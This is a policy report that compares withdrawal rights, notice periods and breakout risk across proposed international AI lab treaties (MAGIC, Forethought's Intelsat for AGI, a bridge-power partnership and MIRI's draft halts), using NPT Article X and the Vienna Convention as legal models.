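# Leaving an international AI lab agreement: withdrawal rights and breakout risk under monopoly and coexistence designs

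## The two lab designs and the ways a state can leave

An international AI lab agreement is a proposed kind of treaty under which several states would jointly found, fund and oversee an AI laboratory. Some proposals are meant to prevent a race toward systems that nobody can control, while others are meant to spare mid-sized countries a lasting dependence on American or Chinese models.

A government considering joining has to decide what to do with its own frontier program, meaning the chips, data centers, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), staff and know-how that the state or its companies use to build the most capable AI. Under a monopoly design, only the joint lab may develop frontier AI, and members close or give up their own frontier programs. Under a coexistence design, national programs continue alongside the joint lab, with or without limits. A state that closes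 its program relies on an institution it cannot control alone. Keeping the program gives the state a hedge, the capacity to act alone if the agreement fails, but its rivals inside the agreement have one too.

No treaty of either kind exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The leaders also reached an understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions, but it appears in no written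 statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Closing the national program

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is a nearly pure monopoly design. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one highly secure facility as the world's only developer of advanced AI. MAGIC's members would impose a moratorium on all other training runs above a set amount of computing power.

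Enforcement would begin with cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Each member would order providers on its territory to refuse runs above the limit, and members would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to require no new domestic monitoring system, since providers already track the size of the runs they host. Later, members would also monitor the supply of advanced chips, for example through a directory, and would withhold chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from states outside the agreement and members that break it.

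The lab would sit in a neutral location. Its scientists would work in compartments, sign non-disclosure agreements with prison as a possible penalty, and accept non-compete clauses that bar them from similar projects afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, though this would somewhat weaken security and control. They want many states to join the moratorium but only a few to take part in the most sensitive research. In return for accepting the ban, the other members would share in the lab's results, at first scientific advances from specialized systems. Narrow AI, such as medical imaging or fraud detection, would remain unrestricted everywhere.

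MAGIC would put safety before speed, which could give members a reason to leave. The lab would start from models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, try to build equally capable versions that are provably safe, and stop and wait if it failed. It could therefore follow its mandate and still remain at a level that a member's own companies had passed before the treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, and their outline of the institution includes no withdrawal procedure.

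A monopoly can also leave the work to existing companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty in plain English, describes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental consortium that operated early communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could pass ordinary decisions alone but not major ones, which require a two-thirds majority. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

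Under Forethought's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is less strict, letting a member train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in a training run) if the project approves and overseers can verify that the model does not gain the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. The project's exclusive right would then cover AI that speeds up AI development, the capability most relevant to a race, while national companies could keep training other large models under license. A state that left this arrangement would therefore already have a working AI industry.

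### Keeping the national program

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's website, is the nearest published plan for a joint lab without a global monopoly. It proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing hardware but without the scale to sustain frontier development alone. They would pool these resources in a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, and contribute money, computing capacity, data or staff in proportions still to be negotiated. Each member's rights to use the resulting models could depend on the size of its contribution.

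Members would not have to close anything under the blueprint. Abecassis and colleagues point to federated learning, a method by which computing centers in several countries contribute to one training process while each keeps full control of its own data and machines. National companies would concentrate on adapting the joint models for particular industries. According to the memo, the new infrastructure would serve national priorities even if AI progress levels off.

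The blueprint is, however, an imperfect example of coexistence. The United States and China stand outside the partnership, and its members are by definition countries with no self-sufficient frontier program to keep. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, against 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. They project that the hardware for a leading computing cluster will rise from about $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, though they warn about the reliability of such figures. They find that "national champions", their term for the strategy of backing domestic AI companies, are expensive and behind the frontier.

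The harder case is a joint lab that includes the United States or China while that country's own companies keep working at full speed. That country would have a complete national program, and the agreement's effect would depend mostly on any limits it placed on that program. Without such limits, a departing member would have no forbidden work to resume. It would lose its access to the joint lab and its say in how the lab is run, and the other members would face much the same competitor as before.

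### What stays in national hands

The two designs look like opposites on paper, but they divide the parts of a frontier program less cleanly than their names suggest.

| Part of the program | Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Abecassis and colleagues: bridge-power partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | National owners keep them; members monitor supply and control exports | Members may buy frontier chips; the project has its own | Members keep theirs and pool part of the capacity |
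| Data centers | National clouds keep running below the training limit; the lab has its own site | Half of the project's computing power is in the US, half in other founding states | A few core facilities, with national centers linked to them |
| Model weights | New frontier weights exist only at the lab | Founding members each hold an encrypted part, if this proves feasible | Founding members choose between licensing, central operation and open release |
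| Staff | Lab scientists accept non-compete clauses | Companies under contract do the development | Core facilities recruit researchers, many of them from abroad; national companies continue |
| Know-how | The lab vets research before sharing it, even with members' researchers | The project owns the intellectual property | Members share joint results and protect what they brought in |

MAGIC's ban applies to the use of computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues mention that members could consolidate hardware, but they assume in their enforcement plan that commercial data centers would keep operating under a cap. Many of the chips that serve ordinary customers could also train a large model, so a member that has closed its frontier program in law may still have much of it on its territory. The outline also leaves open whether companies must delete or surrender the weights they already hold.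 A departing member would find it harder to recover people and recent methods, because the best researchers would have moved to the joint lab under contracts that restrict their later work, and the lab would release its findings only after vetting.

For the United States, Forethought's plan produces almost the reverse. If American companies win the contracts, the engineers and their practical experience stay in American firms, whatever the treaty says about intellectual property. Half of the project's computing power is also in the United States. The finished weights are the main thing Washington could not use alone. New Zealand, also a founding member, would hold part of the encrypted weights, a share of the votes and access to a kill switch that shuts down the project's data centers. It could use these to check the other members, but they would give it little basis for a frontier program.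 A departing state's position therefore depends on where the treaty places the machines and contracts, as well as on the lab's design.

### Four routes out

A state can stop following an international AI lab agreement by withdrawing lawfully, breaching it openly or secretly, or seizing joint assets on its territory.

Withdrawal means leaving by the procedure in the treaty. The state announces its decision and its obligations end after a notice period, so the other members know the date in advance. The consequences depend on the plan. MAGIC's export controls apply to every state outside the agreement, so leaving would by itself cut a former member off from advanced chips. Forethought's plan penalizes racing instead. A non-member that verifiably refrains from frontier training and from aggression against members counts as "in good standing" and receives a share of the profits and access to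 some of the project's models. Only a state that loses this status is shut out of AI-related trade. A former member could therefore keep some of the benefits by meeting those conditions.

In an open breach, the state remains a party to the agreement but openly starts forbidden training, for instance by telling its cloud providers to ignore the limit. The other parties get no notice period, but they know what is happening, and under MAGIC they could apply the same export controls to the offender as to an outsider.

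A secret breach deprives them of that certainty. In MAGIC, the first monitors are companies under the jurisdiction of the government that may want to cheat, so the members' checks on one another matter a great deal. Monitoring also gets harder over time. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that better algorithms could make advanced models so small and cheap that a threshold based on computing power stops working. They propose lowering the threshold as methods improve, but each reduction brings more training runs under surveillance. Under coexistence with limits, inspectors would also have to distinguish an excessive run from lawful ones of similar size, whereas under a complete ban any large run outside the joint lab is a violation.

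Seizure is possible only for a state that hosts all or part of the lab. The host takes over the buildings and machines and, if it can, the weights, and so acquires the work that all members paid for. It can do this without first renouncing the treaty. Forethought treats as a central danger the possibility that the United States takes full control of the data centers once the project has created AGI. To guard against this, its plan gives the leaders of all founding members access to the kill switches and requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. However, Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible", and a model in use has to be readable to the chips that run it, half of which would be in the United States. A kill switch can stop a data center, but whoever controls the site keeps the chips unless the switch destroys them.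 MAGIC's neutral location would keep the strongest members from controlling the lab but would leave everyone dependent on the host's neutrality. The bridge-power partnership would have several core facilities, which should reduce what any one host can take.

States can combine these routes. A government might train in secret and announce its withdrawal once it has the results, or use a notice period to prepare a seizure. Breakout means resuming forbidden development, openly or secretly, whether in breach of the agreement or after withdrawing from it.

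### The right to leave and the ability to race

A state's right to leave comes from the treaty and the law behind it, but its ability to race comes from the frontier program, so it can have either without the other. A bridge power could legally leave its partnership and still lack the chips and money to build a frontier model alone. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have companies, engineers and machines even if the treaty had no exit clause. Making withdrawal difficult would therefore restrain the United States only as far as it cares about the law or the penalties.

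The distinction matters most for warning. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the state reaches a stated capability, and the response window is the time in which the other parties can still respond effectively. Suppose a state with a closed program needs eight months to rehire staff and assemble chips, which the treaty permits, and then four months of forbidden training to reach the capability. It announces its withdrawal, prepares during the six-month notice period and for two months afterward, and finishes training after twelve months in total. It would also have taken twelve months without a notice period, because the preparation takes longer than the notice.

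Suppose a second state has kept its staff and chips ready and needs only the four months of training. If it withdraws lawfully, it must wait six months before it starts, so the others have ten months from the announcement before it finishes. If it breaches openly, they have four months. If it trains in secret and they discover the run in the third month, they have about one month. The notice period gives the others extra time only against the state that kept its capacity, and that state gains the most by ignoring the notice period.

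## Treaty law: NPT Article X and the right to withdraw

The closest legal model for leaving an AI lab agreement is Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they keep access to peaceful nuclear technology. The recognized nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament. The NPT has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). For most parties, this arrangement resembles a monopoly design because they give up a dangerous capability in exchange for a share of the benefits.

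### The wording of Article X.1

The three-sentence withdrawal clause gives each party the right to leave "in exercising its national sovereignty", so a party needs no permission from the other parties, the inspectors or the UN Security Council. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the clause to a proposal by the United States.

A state may withdraw only if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject matter have put its supreme interests in danger. An event is something that has happened, so a new government's dislike of the treaty would not be enough by itself. The subject matter is wider than the ban on acquiring weapons. The preamble, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, also refers to the danger of nuclear war and to safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspections of peaceful nuclear work.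 A neighbor's bomb program would clearly qualify, even if the neighbor had never joined the treaty, but a tariff dispute would not. Joyner (2012) asked whether Iran could withdraw unilaterally. Iran now has a stronger argument, because Israel and the United States bombed safeguarded Iranian sites in 2025 and 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Into the Final Week*).

The NPT does not define "supreme interests". The phrase suggests something close to national survival or basic security, rather than ordinary commercial or diplomatic advantage. The same wording in an AI treaty would restrict withdrawal less in practice, because AI affects so much of what a government does. A state could plausibly connect a cyberattack, a rival's progress outside the agreement or years of lost economic growth to the treaty's subject matter, and call any of them a threat to its supreme interests.

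The remaining two sentences require the departing state to notify all other parties and the Security Council three months in advance, and to state in its notice the events that it regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests. Other governments then have specific claims to dispute.

The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, traces the NPT's withdrawal clause to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which required a departing state to notify only the other parties. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union added notice to the Security Council and other wording. The institute interprets these additions as a change in the clause's meaning and intent.

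### Who judges the reasons

The words "if it decides" make Article X a self-judging clause, meaning that the withdrawing state decides whether the conditions for withdrawal are met. Without such words, a court can form its own view. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice considered a treaty exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The court judged necessity for itself because the exception did not refer to what a party considered necessary.

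Other states can still contest the use of a self-judging clause. In 2008, in a dispute between Djibouti and France, the International Court of Justice held that a state must use this kind of discretion in good faith. A government that invented an event would fail that test, but it would be much harder to fault a government for exaggerating a real one. The NPT also has no clause that sends such disputes to a court.

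Legal scholars have looked for firmer limits. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) correctly call the right to withdraw qualified, because a party may leave only if it decides that the required events have occurred. But this limits a party little, since it makes that decision itself. *Right to Withdraw from the NPT* makes a stronger argument, based on the Security Council's power under the UN Charter to act against threats to international peace. The Council could impose sanctions on a state that had fully complied with Article X, regardless of how good its reasons for leaving were.

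The Security Council's permanent members can veto action against a state that withdraws. The United States and China, the two states best placed to race after leaving an AI treaty, both have a veto. The Council could therefore restrain only members with less capacity or fewer protectors, and it may fail to act even against a weaker state. It did nothing when North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*.

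Governments can also refuse to recognize a withdrawal, as many NPT parties have done in North Korea's case. They can then treat the state as still bound by the treaty and its weapons work as a violation. This gives them a legal basis for penalties, but it does not restore inspections.

### Notice periods in other treaties

The wording of Article X, with small changes, is standard in arms control. The exceptions show that negotiators had other choices.

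| Treaty and article | Notice period | Reason the state must give |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967), XVI | 1 year, and no notice during the treaty's first year in force | None |
| NPT (1968), X.1 | 3 months | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests, with a statement of the events |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), XIII | 3 months | Same as the NPT |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972), XV | 6 months | Same as the NPT |
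| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987), XV | 6 months | Same as the NPT |
| START I (1991), XVII | 6 months | Same as the NPT |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), XVI | 90 days | Same as the NPT |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), IX; not in force | 6 months | Same as the NPT |
| New START (2010), XIV; expired in 2026 | 3 months | Same as the NPT |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), 17 | 12 months, longer if the state is in an armed conflict when they end | Same as the NPT |

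Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys several of these clauses for use in an AI treaty. He gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but under Article X.1 it is three. That difference is large in AI, where a few months can separate the leading developers.

Three months is also short for a treaty. Finke reports that a notice period of four months would be only at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. In the previous section's example of a state that keeps its chips and staff ready, a three-month notice period would let the state finish its four months of training seven months after announcing its withdrawal, instead of ten.

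The 2017 nuclear prohibition treaty has the strictest withdrawal terms. If the departing state is party to an armed conflict when its twelve-month notice period ends, it stays bound until it no longer is. The rule therefore blocks withdrawal when a government would most readily claim that its supreme interests were in danger. No state with nuclear weapons has signed the treaty.

A lock-in period is another way to delay exit. Parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change could not announce a withdrawal during its first three years, and they must then give a year's notice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, had a lock-in of about 14 years and a notice period of two years, but a government did not have to give a reason for leaving. A lock-in protects the other members only in a treaty's early years. For an AI lab, those could be the years when members are closing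 their programs and moving staff, and so have the most to lose from an early departure.

### A treaty without an exit clause

If a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, the default rules come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has never ratified this convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no provision on ending or leaving it, Article 56 allows a party to leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The party must then give at least twelve months' notice. The UN Charter is a prominent treaty without an exit clause.

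If governments turned the MAGIC proposal into a treaty without adding the withdrawal procedure that its outline lacks, lawful exit would be harder than if they copied Article X. A member that wanted to leave would need either the agreement of every other member or a convincing argument that the founders had meant to permit withdrawal. Even if that argument succeeded, the notice period would be four times as long as the NPT's.

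A case about dams suggests how a court might treat a joint laboratory. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a system of locks and dams on the Danube, in a treaty with no exit clause. Hungary later abandoned its part of the work and declared the treaty terminated. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had no right to do so. One reason it gave was that the treaty created a lasting regime of joint investment and operation. A treaty founding a jointly owned AI lab would fit that description well. Slovakia, which had inherited the treaty, won the legal argument but did not get the project, because Hungary still did not build the dam it had abandoned.

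#### Changed circumstances

If the treaty has no exit clause, a state could also invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. Finke thinks a likely case would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the members.

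The argument would face two difficulties. First, the founders of an AI treaty would almost certainly foresee progress by outsiders, and Finke himself recommends a withdrawal clause largely because of this possibility. Second, an outsider's progress would make restraint a greater disadvantage for members without changing what they had promised. Hungary made a similar claim about the Danube project, citing political change, poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge, and the court rejected it.

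#### Breach by another member

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how parties can respond to a material breach, which is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties to a multilateral treaty can agree unanimously to suspend or terminate it, for the offender alone or for everyone. Any one of them can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party. This rule suits arms control, in which each state limits its weapons because the others do.

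If an AI treaty banned training, one member's forbidden training run could release all the others from the ban. They would then be free to race, but only a member that had kept the means to train as a hedge could start at once.

An explicit exit clause would not necessarily displace these rules. Nielsen and Simpson cite the view that withdrawal clauses in multilateral disarmament treaties leave other grounds for termination in place, particularly breach by another party and changed circumstances. A state could invoke either ground to avoid a notice period, although its partners would probably dispute the claim.

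### Leaving with capacity built as a member

The main gap in Article X is that a withdrawing state keeps the nuclear facilities and expertise it built up as a member. Article IV protects every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so a member may build an enrichment plant, train engineers and buy reactors, provided it accepts safeguards and does not divert material to weapons. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Once the state has left, the NPT no longer bars it from making weapons, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA ends too, because such agreements last only as long as membership. A state can therefore do the slow work lawfully, under inspection and with foreign help, and leave the shorter final steps until after withdrawal.

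Article 70 of the Vienna Convention only partly settles what a state owes after it withdraws from a treaty. Withdrawal releases the state from further performance, but it does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations created by carrying out the treaty before the exit. It is hard to decide which rule covers the duty to accept inspectors at a reactor that the state imported as a member. If accepting them is further performance, the duty ends on the day of withdrawal. If the state acquired the reactor on the understanding that its use would stay peaceful, the duty arguably survives as an existing legal situation.

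An AI treaty could have the same gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning large training runs while letting AI chips continue to run existing models in monitored facilities. Unless the treaty provided otherwise, a member that left could end the monitoring and keep the chips on its territory. The gap would be wider under coexistence, where the member could also lawfully keep the rest of its frontier program.

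### Proposals to tighten withdrawal

Most proposed reforms would keep the right to withdraw but attach lasting consequences to using it. *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (Vienna Group of Ten, 2024) sets out a detailed version. Despite its name, the group had eleven member countries, including Australia, Canada and Sweden. It wanted the NPT's parties to endorse a set of principles on Article X at their regular review conference in 2026. Twelve countries, including Japan, Germany, Mexico and Nigeria, made similar requests in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026).

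Both groups hold that a state remains liable after withdrawal for violations it committed as a member. This is the least controversial fix because it restates customary law, but it only affects states that cheated before leaving. The gap is so hard to close because a state can obey every rule until the day it withdraws.

Safeguards that continue after withdrawal would also apply to a state that leaves lawfully. The Vienna Group of Ten would keep all nuclear material, equipment and technology that a state acquired under Article IV under IAEA safeguards or "fallback safeguards", which do not depend on NPT membership. In a background note, the group extends the peaceful-use restriction to facilities a state developed itself. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative adds that existing obligations continue to cover scientific and technological information. Inspectors can count fuel rods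 and seal storage rooms, but they have no comparable way to monitor engineers' knowledge.

A third repair would work through supply contracts. The Initiative wants exporters to reserve the right to demand back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer ends or withdraws from its safeguards agreement, or if the IAEA's board finds it in breach. The right would cover plutonium or other weapons-usable material that the buyer had produced with the supplies. The Vienna Group of Ten would also let suppliers require dismantling. The buyer accepts these terms in a separate contract, so they would still bind it after it left the treaty. An AI lab agreement could use the same method for advanced chips, which come from few suppliers.

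The Security Council endorsed much of this in Resolution 1887, adopted unanimously in September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, including the events the state cites as its reasons, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It also encouraged exporters to demand the return clause, in wording that the Initiative's 2026 paper repeats almost exactly. The resolution makes a prompt debate more likely, but it prescribes no penalty, and any permanent member can still veto one.

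### Objections and the 2026 Review Conference

One objection to the proposals is that they would add conditions the parties never accepted. Article X contains no duty to return equipment or admit inspectors after leaving, and a review conference cannot add one. An amendment needs votes from a majority of the parties, including all the nuclear-weapon states and all the parties on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the states that ratify it. A government that wanted to be able to leave without these conditions could decline to ratify. Supporters can reply that continuing liability is already law and that suppliers may set their own terms of sale. This reply is weaker for safeguards on facilities that a state built without foreign help.

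The right to withdraw also matters for fairness. Non-nuclear states gave up weapons in exchange for a promise of disarmament that many of them consider unfulfilled, and the possibility of leaving is one of the few ways they can press for it. Nielsen and Simpson discuss suspending membership as another. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in May 2026 that nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume they could neglect their disarmament obligations while other states kept their non-proliferation obligations. Members that close their programs under a monopoly design could make a similar complaint if the joint lab withheld the benefits they expected.

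Strict exit terms may also discourage states from joining or encourage them to cheat. Finke argues that governments will prefer an AI agreement with a plausible way out, since their view of the technology's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a state with too little freedom becomes more likely to violate the agreement. If he is right, a demanding withdrawal clause could lead some states to breach the agreement secretly instead of announcing their departure, leaving the other members without warning. Exit terms that take effect only after withdrawal carry less of this risk than a long notice period, because they do not delay the state's departure. However, a state that would have to return its chips might still conceal its plans.

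The 2026 Review Conference, held in New York over four weeks from late April, did not settle these questions, although the United Nations had listed measures to address withdrawal among the expected subjects. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, prepared four versions of an outcome document but did not put the last one forward for adoption because the delegations could not agree. The final attempts at consensus failed over Iran. References to North Korea, the only state to have announced a withdrawal, had already been dropped from the draft.

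The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. It left Article X unchanged and adopted none of the proposals to tighten it. The next review conference will be in 2031.

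## Exit provisions in the draft AI treaties

Draft AI treaties mostly start from the wording of Article X. The drafts with an exit clause would cap large training runs but would not create a lab. The two plans for a monopoly lab, MAGIC and Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, include no procedure for leaving it. Anyone studying how a state could leave a joint lab must therefore reason from treaties that do not create one.

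Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) stays closest to the NPT. The strictest terms come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. MIRI published its first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its second version, from November 2025, is the agreement by Scher and colleagues. Finke recommends exit terms without drafting a full treaty.

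| Draft | Notice period | Reason the state must have | What the state must do before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti: compute cap | 6 months | Supreme interests, with a statement of the events | Nothing further |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and Scher and colleagues: halt | 12 months | Supreme interests, with no statement of the events | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and help inspectors certify that it cannot build dangerous AI |
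| Finke: compute cap for five years | 4 months | Extraordinary events | Nothing further |
| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | No exit clause | None stated | None stated |
| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | No exit procedure in the outline | None stated | None stated |

### Lab plans without an exit clause

Hausenloy and colleagues leave out the specific rules needed to enforce MAGIC's ban. Miotti, one of the three authors, later drafted a treaty that could fill part of that gap. It would ban states from developing, possessing or using AI systems above a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations. It would also commit them to negotiate an international agency that resembles an early form of MAGIC. The agency would research powerful AI and be allowed to lift the ban once it has compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely.

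The exit clause in Miotti's draft repeats the conditions in Article X of the NPT and doubles the notice period to six months. The departing state notifies the UN Secretary-General and lists the events that led to its decision, but it does not have to give anything up. It reports the locations of its large concentrations of advanced chips only while it is a member. If governments attached this clause to MAGIC, they would reproduce the main gap in Article X, because a member could leave after six months with every chip on its territory.

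Forethought's draft treaty covers membership, obligations, benefits, management and voting, but it has no article on withdrawal. It is an interim arrangement that must be renegotiated within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. A dissatisfied member could have to wait almost two decades for the renegotiation, and the draft leaves open what happens if the members cannot agree on definitive terms.

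Without a withdrawal clause, the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply, and the interim term could support either side of a dispute. A member could argue that states joining a provisional, investor-funded body do not agree to stay forever. The others could reply that the founders set a date for reconsidering the whole arrangement, so they meant everyone to stay until then.

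The draft is more detailed about how non-members are treated. A non-member in good standing gets a share of the profits, access to models, and a commitment that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A state that loses good standing by racing or attacking a member is excluded from AI-related trade and, more seriously, loses the sovereignty commitment. Even a former member that behaves well would lose the right to buy frontier chips, which is a benefit of membership.

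These penalties would fall unevenly. Forethought classes both enforcement and the judgment on good standing as major decisions. The United States has enough votes to block these alone, but New Zealand and the Netherlands do not. The other members therefore cannot penalize the United States without its consent while it is a member. The draft does not specify what would happen to its shares if it left. If it kept them with their votes, it could also block a finding that it had lost good standing.

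### A duty to disarm before leaving

Both MIRI versions contain nearly the same Article XV. The agreement has unlimited duration, and a party may withdraw under the NPT's supreme-interests condition by giving the agreement's technical body twelve months' notice. Unlike the NPT, the article does not require the state to name the events that prompted its withdrawal, so other governments would have no stated reasons to contest. This omission is surprising in a text that is so strict elsewhere.

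During the twelve months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move all "covered chip clusters" out of its territory to approved control or permanently disable them. A covered cluster has more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the duty would reach every commercial AI data center in the country. The duty also covers equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

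Other articles would make the duty practicable by ensuring that inspectors already have a list to check against when a state gives notice. Under the September draft, each party must gather its clusters into declared facilities within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and give the agency a register of chips, with serial numbers where available. Each party must also update the register at least every 90 days and announce each planned transfer 14 days ahead. The agency counts a broken chip as working until it has certified the chip's destruction.

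The September draft also considers the risk of withdrawal much earlier. Members could normally trade AI chips among themselves, but sales of chip-making equipment would depend on an assessment of whether the buyer might divert it or leave the treaty. This would limit what a member could build up before leaving. It could also create a grievance, because a government that the agency judged unreliable would have accepted the ban but received less access to equipment than its partners.

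MIRI's draft requires a withdrawing state to disarm while it is still a party, which avoids the dispute under the NPT over what a state owes after it has left. Refusing to disarm is therefore an ordinary breach, and the state remains responsible for it after the exit date. However, Article XV does not make certification a condition of leaving. A state that obstructed inspectors for the whole year before its exit would still leave on schedule and keep its chips, though it would be in breach of the agreement.

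The duty would also allow sets of chips below the threshold to stay where they are, and the article does not mention researchers or model weights. Inspectors could presumably ask for the weights of any dangerous model before certifying that the state was unable to deploy one, but they could do much less about what the state's engineers know.

#### Protective Actions

Both versions allow parties to take "Protective Actions" against a former member. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them against any state, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, the party must first use sanctions and similar measures. It must also publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to treat a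 measured action as aggression and not to retaliate.

That promise would lapse for a state that has left. A treaty also cannot bind an outsider without its consent, so the departed state would keep its protection under the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. MIRI's drafts rely on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject strikes against a danger that is still developing. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as evidence that a former member can still face consequences. The Security Council imposed those sanctions, so they show that the Council can act against a state that has left a treaty, but they are weak support for military action by individual governments.

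#### Why the clause fits a monopoly lab

MIRI's agreement is a halt and does not create a lab. It includes a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions later. Finke also discusses such a project as a possible condition, and assumes that everyone outside it would stay under the original limits. The halt would then become a monopoly design, because national programs would still be banned.

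Exit poses largely the same problem under a halt as under a monopoly. A member has stopped frontier training but still has chips that serve ordinary users, and the other members fear that it will leave and use them for a forbidden training run. MIRI's clause is the only published attempt to remove those chips before the member leaves. For a real lab, the clause would need additions, including rules on the departing member's investment, its nationals on the staff and its access to the lab's models.

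Under a halt, a single state that resumes training could soon be ahead because all the others have stopped. Under a monopoly, however, the joint lab may already be far ahead of a state that leaves, which gives the remaining members some protection if the lab has used its time well. A lab that had paused for safety, as MAGIC might, would protect them less.

Under coexistence, a duty to disarm would make little sense because the members never agreed to stop their own work. A coexistence treaty that set limits could require a departing member to stay within them for a notice period, but taking away its chips would leave it with less than the treaty allowed it as a member.

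### What changed between September and November

The withdrawal article is nearly the same in both versions of MIRI's draft treaty, but the institutions around it differ. In the September version, a departing state deals with an International Superintelligence Agency, whose 15-member executive council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and makes most decisions by simple majority. The November version replaces the agency with a Coalition Technical Body under an Executive Council that initially consists of only the United States and China.

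A smaller state's withdrawal would become a matter between it and those two governments. Any chips it did not destroy would be placed under control approved by their council, instead of by an agency answerable to all parties. The November draft also lets the Executive Council amend the agreement by its own consensus, whereas under the September draft an amendment failed if any party rejected it. A member outside the council that objects can only accept the amendment or withdraw, and withdrawing means giving up its chips.

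The September draft lets a majority of the council approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site within 24 hours. The November draft requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory while preparing to leave. These two countries would gain the most from the change if either wanted to withdraw. The November draft partly compensates for this by giving each its own verification effort and entitling both to everything the technical body learns. Each would therefore know a good deal about the other's exit but have less power to send in inspectors.

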